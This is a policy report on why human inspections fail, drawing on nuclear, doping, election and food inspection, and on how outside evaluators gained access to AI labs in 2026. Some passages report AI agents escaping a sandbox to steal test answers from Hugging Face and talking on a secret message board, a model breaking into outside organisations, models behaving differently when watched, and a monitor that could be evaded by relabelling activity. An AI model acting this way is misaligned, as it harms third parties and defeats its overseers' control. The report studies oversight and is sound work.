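# How on-site human inspectors fail, and what that means for inspecting AI labs

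## What on-site inspectors do, and who inspects AI labs now

On-site inspectors go into the place where an activity happens and check whether it follows the rules. The usual alternatives are to read the reports a factory files, test the goods it sells or photograph it from a satellite. These methods are cheaper, cause less friction and are good enough for many purposes. Governments and treaty bodies send inspectors in when too much of what matters can't be checked from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, meat production, drug manufacturing and international nuclear safeguards among the fields that already use on-site inspection.

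In this report, the host is the state, company, team or authority under inspection, and the inspectorate is the body that employs and directs the inspectors. Inspectors can be on site and still miss what is wrong there. During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Their mandate covered the material that Iraq had declared, and they checked that material correctly and found it in order. During the same period, Iraq was working towards a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site.

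Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began admitting outside evaluators to their offices in 2026. These arrangements are so new that almost everything known about how inspections fail comes from older fields.

### The tasks of an inspection

Inspectors first need a basis for entry, which may be a treaty, a statute, a contract or the host's goodwill. Which one they have matters if the host changes its mind about giving them access. Their independence can depend on whether the host helps choose them, who pays them and where they hope to work next. They also need time and technical knowledge, because even an honest inspector will not find much with two days and no understanding of the machinery.

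Timing also matters, because a month's notice gives a host a month to clean up. So does the choice of targets. Routine inspections mostly cover only declared sites, which are places or activities that the host has reported to the inspectorate. A host that knows both the inspection schedule and the list of declared sites can move a violation to a time or place that inspectors won't check, which is called displacement. Timing and targets therefore do much to determine the detection probability, the chance that an inspection scheme finds a violation that exists.

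Once inside, inspectors collect samples, measurements, documents and computer logs. This evidence is worth little without a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that nobody altered it between collection and analysis. Inspectors also interview staff, who often know what the documents leave out but may fear losing their jobs if they disclose it. Finally, inspectors report their findings, which raises the questions of who may read them, what the host may remove and whether anyone has to act on them. Some inspectorates add a back-check, a second, independent inspection that tests whether the first was accurate.

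The order matters because a weakness early on limits everything after it. For example, even a very good laboratory cannot find a drug in a sample that nobody collected.

### Inspectors in four fields

Arms control inspectors check that states keep to their weapons treaties. The IAEA's inspectors measure uranium and plutonium at civil nuclear plants, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and read the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits, to check whether any material is missing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, does similar work at chemical plants. Both bodies get their right of entry from treaties that the host state chose to join, and states have kept ways to refuse. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state may object to individual inspectors. A state can also withdraw from the treaty. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors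 at the end of 2002 and soon afterwards announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any place, declared or not, where another member suspects a violation, but members have left this power unused for decades.

Doping control officers check athletes for banned substances and methods. An officer turns up at a competition, or unannounced at an athlete's home or training camp, and watches the athlete give a urine sample. The sample is sealed in two numbered bottles in front of the officer and sent to an accredited laboratory. National anti-doping agencies, international sports federations and the organisers of large events send these officers, under a common code that the World Anti-Doping Agency maintains. An athlete gains little by refusing a test, because the code treats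 refusal as a violation, with a ban of up to four years. A government can still obstruct testing, because the officer may need a visa, access to a closed town and a laboratory that the state does not control.

Election observers examine voter lists, the campaign, the voting and the count, and judge them against national law and international commitments. Intergovernmental bodies such as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the European Union send observers, as do private organisations such as the Carter Center and domestic citizens' groups. Foreign observers need an invitation, and accreditation from the authorities they will assess, so the host country can keep them out by refusing. They cannot halt a count or order a new one, so any influence they have comes from what they publish.

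Food safety inspectors check slaughterhouses, factories and restaurants for contamination and the habits that lead to it. Government agencies send them under national law. In American slaughterhouses, resident inspectors from the Department of Agriculture, who are stationed permanently at one site, examine animals before and after slaughter. The Food and Drug Administration inspects most other American food plants only once every few years. A meat company that turns the inspector away has to close, because it cannot legally sell meat without the government's mark of inspection. Private auditors also inspect producers, often at the producer's expense, and a producer who dislikes one auditor can usually find another.

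### How inspections fail

Much of what has gone wrong in these fields involves capture, resource starvation or legal obstruction. Capture means that inspectors serve the host or another interested party instead of their mandate. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, for example, staff of the anti-doping laboratory helped swap Russian athletes' tainted urine for clean urine. Resource starvation means that an inspectorate has too few people, too little money or too little skill for its mandate. Charnock and colleagues report that outsiders who investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in 2026 faced so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Legal obstruction is the use of law, contract or procedure to deny, delay or narrow an inspection. In 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, which its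 agreement allowed it to do.

The categories overlap, since a legal restriction can also starve inspectors of staff. Before its 2021 parliamentary election, for example, Russia capped the number of foreign observers, citing the pandemic, and the OSCE's election office called off its mission because it could not do the job with so few people.

### Access to AI labs in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely. A developer let them send questions to a version of the model through an API, an interface for other software, and they reported how it behaved. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reveals little about how a company uses its own models. Developers now give much of their research and programming to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. An evaluator who has only API access cannot see what those agents are allowed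 to access or whether anyone is monitoring them. The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents.

The first one took place in March 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A researcher from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking to find weaknesses in) part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The researcher found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was a pilot with one evaluator and one subject, but it is decent evidence that outsiders can find problems a company's own staff have missed.

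The second followed an accident. In the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, all aimed at stealing the solutions to the test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble. By then, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

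OpenAI let in two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, covering events from 26 June to 13 July. They could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Unlike Iraq and most other hosts in the history of inspection, which knew of any violations they were hiding, OpenAI did not know for a week or more what its own systems had done. An inspector at a lab therefore has to look for violations the lab would want to know about as well as any it would rather hide.

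Both engagements were one-off arrangements. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to embed outside evaluators in the company on a standing basis. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Because outsiders would find a promise to slow down hard to believe, he proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic would admit them without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the offer as permanent. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that it includes desks, access badges and a right to publish key findings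 without editorial control by Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support within hours.

Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Critics attacked the comparison within days. Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR's staff are too few, that they have strong social ties to people at AI companies (as METR itself says), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority they hold. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls seating auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Gyges is plainly right about authority, because a bank examiner's access rests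 on statute and the bank cannot end it. But a flat no goes too far, because the March pilot found weaknesses that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic wanted to know about those weaknesses, however, so the pilot doesn't show what would happen with a finding that a company would prefer to bury.

OpenAI set out its own terms for safety assessors on 22 September. They included four areas for assessment, seven principles for the assessors, and time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

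A week later, on 29 September, the White House unveiled an executive order together with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed: SpaceX (by then merged with xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Microsoft is not among the six, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has signalled general support for embedded assessment.

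Anthropic moved first, reporting in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's break-in. It asks evaluators to have expertise in how tests of frontier models can mislead, and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

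The team's first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which works on reading the internal workings of models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The terms the assessors have published are narrower than Altman's September promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" over four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded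 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models and a selection of internal tests, each of which OpenAI must approve beforehand. OpenAI also decides on any request for more. The announcement says explicitly that this is not comparable to employee-level access.

Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI's claim to have fulfilled the accord is plausible, since the accord asks for less than the pledge. The pilot may still be a first step, as OpenAI and Transluce plan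 a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

The accord had set out four commitments and no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after the six companies met the government's AI task force. As listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they are these:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
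| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The commitment to hire an auditor also doesn't settle what the auditor may see. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm whose staff read documents in the auditor's own offices and never get a badge to enter the company's buildings.

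As of early December 2026, outsiders work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them, regardless of any audit duties imposed by statutes such as Illinois' SB 315. Amodei has since turned towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for an AI law and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as steps towards them.

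### What inspectors at a lab could check

A training run is the long computation that produces a model or reshapes its behaviour. Inspectors could compare the run with what the company has said about it and look for harm caused by the training itself. Apollo Research plans to examine whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment (the match between what a model pursues and what its developers intend) or control. Testing only the finished model is a poor substitute, because by then it may have learned to behave well when examined.

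The 2026 engagements have concentrated on internal use of models, and the Hugging Face incident showed why. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether the company's monitors cover everything important its agents do, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether a person reviews the flags and acts on them. A monitor whose alarms nobody reads would still pass a purely technical test. Finding out whether anyone reads them requires talking to staff and reading old incident reports, which evaluators can't do through remote testing.

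Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from doing damage, such as filters that block help with biological weapons or limits on what an agent may do without permission. An inspector can try to break them. This work is complicated because a model, unlike a carcass or a fuel rod, can respond to the inspector. In August Transluce found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI lab.

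Security covers both outsiders breaking in and agents breaking out. The most valuable thing in the building is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Computing hardware is the most physical thing inspectors could check, and the most familiar to a nuclear inspector. They could count the chips in a data centre, read its power meters and compare its job records with the training runs the company has reported. This would matter most if developers agreed to slow down, because a hidden training run still needs chips and electricity. OpenAI says its four assessments cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. It does not list weight theft or hardware.

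Older fields have safeguards for most of these targets, but a safeguard that works in a slaughterhouse may depend on conditions found only there. Before borrowing one, an AI inspection program needs to establish what made it work, whether that condition exists at an AI lab, and what could replace it if not. A resident meat inspector, for example, has power because the plant cannot sell without the inspector's mark. Nothing in the 2026 pledges or the accord's dated commitments makes a model's release depend on an evaluator's approval. A board, an insurer or a large customer could supply some of the same pressure by refusing to go ahead without the evaluator's report, if it was willing to lose money by doing so.

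## Securing a legal right to enter

Most hosts accept inspection in principle and then dispute details, such as whether the agreement covers a particular building, whether an inspector's papers are in order or how many people may come. These objections are often lawful, or at least arguable, and the host can hide or remove evidence during the dispute. Many hosts can also withdraw the consent that the inspection depends on.

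### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Few inspectors have had stronger rights on paper than those sent to Iraq after the Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687, of April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors chasing trucks loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. The Council responded in August with Resolution 707, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors chose.

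Iraq defied the resolution within six weeks. On 23 September a team under David Kay of the IAEA found papers from the nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi officials took the papers away and later returned only some of them. At another building the next day, the team refused to hand over what it had collected, and Iraqi guards refused to let it leave. The 44 inspectors spent four days in the car park, where Kay gave interviews to journalists around the world by satellite telephone. The Security Council backed the team, and on 28 September, after the two sides had drawn up a joint list of the papers, Iraq let the inspectors leave with them. The inspectors had the same legal rights on both days, but in the car park they kept hold of the evidence, journalists were following the story, and the Council could credibly threaten force.

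Iraq had more success with narrower objections. In July 1992 it kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture, where they expected to find weapons documents. The inspectors watched the building from the street for 17 days, then left after repeated threats and an attack on one of them. Iraq then agreed to admit a team from countries that had not fought in the Gulf War. That team found nothing, but nobody had watched the exits for almost a week before it entered. In 1996 UNSCOM accepted special rules that let only a few inspectors in at first at sites Iraq called sensitive.

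The largest dispute of this kind concerned eight "presidential sites", which Iraq declared off limits in late 1997. They covered roughly 30 square kilometres and held more than a thousand buildings. On 23 February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan signed a memorandum in Baghdad that opened the sites, provided that senior diplomats accompanied the inspectors. The visits began a month later. UNSCOM's deputy head, Charles Duelfer, reported that Iraq had plainly emptied the sites beforehand. Annan had a good reason to compromise, since the alternative was an American bombing campaign. But the Security Council's resolutions did not exempt presidential property, and Iraq had gained several months by inventing the category.

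Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections in August 1998 and with UNSCOM altogether on 31 October. It gave way in mid-November, when American bombers were already in the air. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. On 16 December he withdrew the inspectors for their safety, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Iraq did not expel them, as people often say, but it then kept them out for almost four years. The threat of force had upheld the inspectors' right of entry since 1991, and the air strikes that carried out that threat ended the inspections.

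### North Korea and Iran

Most nuclear inspections have a much weaker legal basis, an agreement between the IAEA and a state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If routine visits don't give the agency enough information, it can ask for a special inspection of other places. Under the standard agreement, it gets that access "in agreement with the State". Disputes go to arbitration, unless the agency's board decides the matter is urgent and tells the state to act at once.

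The IAEA tried this procedure in North Korea in 1993. North Korea had declared that it once separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but the agency's chemical analysis pointed to several batches over several years. Two undeclared sites near the Yongbyon reactor looked like stores for waste from the separation, and samples from them could have settled the question. In February the agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with the agreement. The board backed Blix and gave North Korea one month to comply. Before the deadline, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty.

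The Security Council only called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States then let it put off the inspection until two new power reactors were well on the way to completion. Nobody finished the reactors, and the inspectors never saw the sites. Since then, the IAEA has not formally demanded a special inspection of an unwilling state.

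In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the core group of inspectors who knew its nuclear plants best, including specialists in enrichment. Visits continued, but with less experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the withdrawal disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran did not have to show that any of the inspectors had done anything wrong. If a state's repeated objections get in the way of inspections, the director general may refer the matter to the board, but the agreement does not allow the board to impose an inspector.

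Iran went further in 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations, and over the next ten days Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation, which took effect on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. The IAEA maintains that the safeguards agreement has no provision for suspension, while Iran points out, correctly, that nobody had ever agreed on how to inspect a bombed plant. Iran and the IAEA settled on a procedure in Cairo in September, but Iran abandoned it after European governments restored UN sanctions.

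By that November, inspectors had returned to some undamaged plants but not to the bombed enrichment sites. They had lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. They still had not returned to the bombed sites when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

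The Chemical Weapons Convention was designed to close these gaps. A member state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection demanded by another member. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote, within 12 hours, that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

After that, the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let it inside within 108 hours. The two sides may negotiate the boundary of the area, but if they still disagree after three days, the host's proposal stands, provided it meets the treaty's conditions. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. Inside, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to a random selection of rooms,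 but it must then find another way to show that it is complying with the treaty.

The convention also limits when a state can object to individual inspectors. A state can reject an inspector when the organisation circulates its general list of names, or later, but a later rejection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has notice of a particular inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team. This rule would have prevented Iran from rejecting inspectors in the middle of a dispute, as it did in 2023, although Iran could still have rejected them in advance.

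No member has used the procedure since the convention came into force in 1997. The United States has accused several other members of violations in its annual compliance reports without requesting an inspection. A government that makes a request has to accuse another state formally and may have to reveal how it knows. If the host removes the evidence in the four and a half days before inspectors get inside, the accuser will have helped to clear it. The accused can also retaliate with a request of its own. The procedure may have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that effect. But the right to enter is of little use if only governments can invoke it and each has reasons not to.

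### Drug testers and election observers

Sun Yang, a Chinese swimmer with three Olympic gold medals, challenged his testers' credentials. On the night of 4 September 2018, three people from a testing company came to his home on behalf of swimming's world federation. The officer in charge had a company card and a general letter of authority. Her two assistants had no accreditation from the company, and one of them had been photographing Sun. Sun gave blood but refused to give urine under those conditions. After hours of argument, a security guard broke the casing of the blood samples with a hammer, and the testers left without them.

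The federation's tribunal cleared Sun because it found the team's papers inadequate. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appealed, and in February 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years, since it was his second offence. The judges found that the papers met the rules. They added that an athlete who doubts the testers' authority should object but leave the samples intact, so that the dispute can be settled later. Switzerland's supreme court annulled the ruling that December because the presiding judge had posted hostile tweets about Chinese people. In June 2021 a new panel again found a violation and set the ban at four years and three months. Sun's objection gained him little, but the blood was lost for good. A letter naming each member of the team would have removed most of his argument and taken little effort.

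That rule works less well when someone other than the athlete blocks the test. British officials took over planning drug tests in Russia after WADA declared the country's own agency non-compliant in November 2015. In June 2016 WADA reported that some athletes had given addresses in closed military towns, which outsiders need permission to enter. Armed agents of the security service had threatened testers with expulsion from the country, and customs officers had opened packages of samples. For these and other reasons, more than 700 planned tests had not taken place in about three and a half months. The code punishes athletes who refuse a test, but it had no comparable penalty for security agents who obstructed testers.

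Election observers have an even weaker claim to entry. In the Copenhagen Document of 1990, the members of what is now the OSCE promised to invite observers to their national elections, but did not say how many or who would decide. For Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, the OSCE's election office judged that it needed 80 observers for several weeks and 420 more around polling day. Russia said it would admit 50, plus ten from the OSCE's parliamentary assembly. On 4 August both bodies announced that they would not send observers. The office had made the same choice in 2007 after a similar cap and long visa delays.

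Staying away was probably right, because sixty people cannot watch an election across eleven time zones, and Russia could have cited their presence as a sign of openness. But their absence also meant that the most experienced observers published no verdict on the vote, which may have suited the government just as well.

### Clauses that helped

Sun's case shows the value of treating refusal as a violation. The penalty for refusing has to match the penalty for the offence the host may be hiding, or a guilty host will refuse. American food law penalises refusal by closing the American market. The Food and Drug Administration cannot force its way into a factory in another country, but under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 it must block imports of food from a foreign plant that has not let its inspectors in within 24 hours of a request.

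For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a refusal to cooperate could count either as a sign that the party has broken the underlying rule or as a separate, procedural violation. The second option is safer because an inspectorate can punish the refusal without claiming to know the reason for it. A host may refuse because it is guilty, but also because it has other secrets or wants to look strong. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, but after the 2003 invasion American search teams found that it had no stockpiles left.

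Deadlines help because the host gains so much from delay, and they work best if the agreement also sets out what happens when they pass. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. North Korea also faced a deadline, but when it passed the IAEA's board had no way to open the sites. The sensible compromise on vetoes is to let a host object to inspectors in advance and for stated reasons, but not once a visit is due. Hosts also need a reason to comply with these clauses. Athletes accept the anti-doping rules because they can't compete otherwise, whereas North Korea could leave its treaty.

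### What European law allows

The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under contracts that the companies can end. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had its own powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if a model may pose a systemic risk in the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also sets out the fines in Article 101. A developer that withholds information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusal is therefore a violation here too, with the same maximum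 fine as breaking the rules themselves.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives officials access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but no right to enter a building. The official text mentions neither premises nor interviews with staff.

However, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for every level of access to the model itself that the developer's employees have. That can include the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at, which is more privacy than most inspectors get.

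The same regulation handles vetoes much as the history suggests it should. The Commission can appoint outside experts, after weighing any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may send "reasoned observations" if it believes an expert fails the criteria, but the Commission decides. The regulation is weaker on timing. Each request must include a deadline, but the regulation sets no maximum, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access, so a cautious office could spend months on letters and meetings.

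Another part of the Act, which lawmakers amended in July, probably does include a right of physical entry. The new provisions cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models underneath. According to a Council of the EU presentation on the original proposal, the AI Office would supervise systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, along with those inside very large online platforms and search engines. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the AI Office can order an inspection of a company under this supervision and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses. If the office needs coercive measures, a national judge checks that they are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's file. The penalties also apply to companies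 that defy the powers in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises.

It is unclear how far an inspection of a chatbot could extend into the laboratory that trained its model. EU officials also have no power to enter premises in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research. Against a company there, the Commission has to rely on fines and its control over access to the European market.

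The first disputes have been about scope. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", and developers whose models may pose systemic risks got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

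By October the AI Office was looking into the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident from the summer, in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), relaying Euronews' reporting in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers replied that the incidents fall under the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

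The lawyers may be right about the wording, in which case the AI Office can examine a model that the public uses but has much weaker grounds to examine one that is still in testing. The summer's incidents happened in testing, so that would be a more serious limit than the missing right of entry. North Korea said in 1993 that the two sites near Yongbyon lay outside its agreement, and the inspectors had no quick way to get a ruling. The EU has a court that can give one, though it may take years.

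Developers can also narrow an inquiry in less visible ways. Most show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the code largely lets developers decide what is relevant, so a company can meet the requirements and disclose little. She recommends that the AI Office publish its own list of the judgement calls that go into a safety claim and make developers account for each one. With that list, an inspector would know what to ask for, which helps when only the developer knows what information exists.

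### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is less ambitious. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to check their claims. In practice, SB 53 relies more on trust than on checking, because state officials receive documents and incident reports but have no right under the law to visit a developer or examine a model.

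Illinois goes further with SB 315. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Because the statute requires an auditor, a developer can't end outside scrutiny altogether. But the developer chooses and hires the auditor, and the two negotiate a contract that sets the terms for entering the building. A developer that finds one auditor too curious can look for another the next year, as food producers can.

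| Basis for access | What outsiders get | Entry to the building | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | Whatever the two sides agree, up to employee-like access | Yes, while the contract lasts | Bad publicity and perhaps damages |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and information | No | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model, possibly with its weights and hosting infrastructure | Not mentioned | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
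| EU AI Act, inspections of AI systems | An inspection, with access and explanations | Probably, inside the EU | Fines and daily penalties |
| California, SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | No | No visit to refuse |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | If the contract allows it | Having no auditor at all breaks the law |

### The case for voluntary access, and the reply

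Voluntary access has so far been much faster than access through legal powers. METR's team was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's offer and published its first report three weeks later. The AI Office got its powers six weeks before the offer, but by mid-October its only known dealings with Anthropic were written questions.

Voluntary access has also gone deeper than anything a regulator has tried. In a pilot at Anthropic, METR found that part of the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could escape that monitoring by changing one setting to relabel its activity. Charnock and colleagues report that METR said some of the flaws it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure. An official with a right of entry but no help from the engineers might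 have missed them.

Companies may also share more when they are not preparing a legal defence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their internal use of AI and disclosed information that was not in their public documents. OpenAI planned for two days of on-site work on the Hugging Face incident, then agreed to two more visits when the investigators had further questions. If officials who could fine OpenAI had asked for the extra visits, its lawyers would probably have wanted to discuss them first.

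All this supports starting with voluntary access but not relying on it, because the evidence comes from occasions when the company wanted the visitors there. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedded assessments, warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. Developers may also turn down one evaluator while welcoming another. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, no pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model, only days before Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for both decisions, but nobody outside the company could overrule them.

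A contract could still borrow much of what worked elsewhere. The developer could object to named evaluators before the engagement starts but not afterwards. It would have to answer each access request within a fixed number of days and give notice before ending the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer grant any further access evaluators request unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing. It would be better still if evaluators could publish the fact of each refusal, since the developer loses little by explaining itself privately. The developer sometimes has to cut off an evaluator's account at once for security, for example if someone has stolen a laptop. The contract can allow this but require the developer to restore access or explain itself within days.

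Such terms would make removing evaluators embarrassing but not impossible. A company can break a contract and pay damages, and courts are usually reluctant to order the parties to keep working together. Evaluators would struggle even to show a financial loss. To find a violation that the company wants to hide, somebody needs a right of entry that the company cannot cancel.

### Hungary's proposal for EU teams inside the labs

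Hungary has proposed something close to that. In October it published an informal discussion paper on AI regulation that includes a plan for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the team would take part while companies were still developing and testing their models. It would assess the risks and could slow or stop work on a model it considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He noted that Amodei had made similar proposals but argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take them over.

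The plan addresses the right gap, because a team with a mandate to be present during development would not have to wait until a model reached the market, and the argument over the research exemption would largely disappear. But the paper is a basis for discussion and has no legal force, and member states would have to agree to much broader powers than they gave the AI Office. The team's power to halt development would also give companies a strong reason to keep it away from anything doubtful. A team that could only report might avoid this problem.

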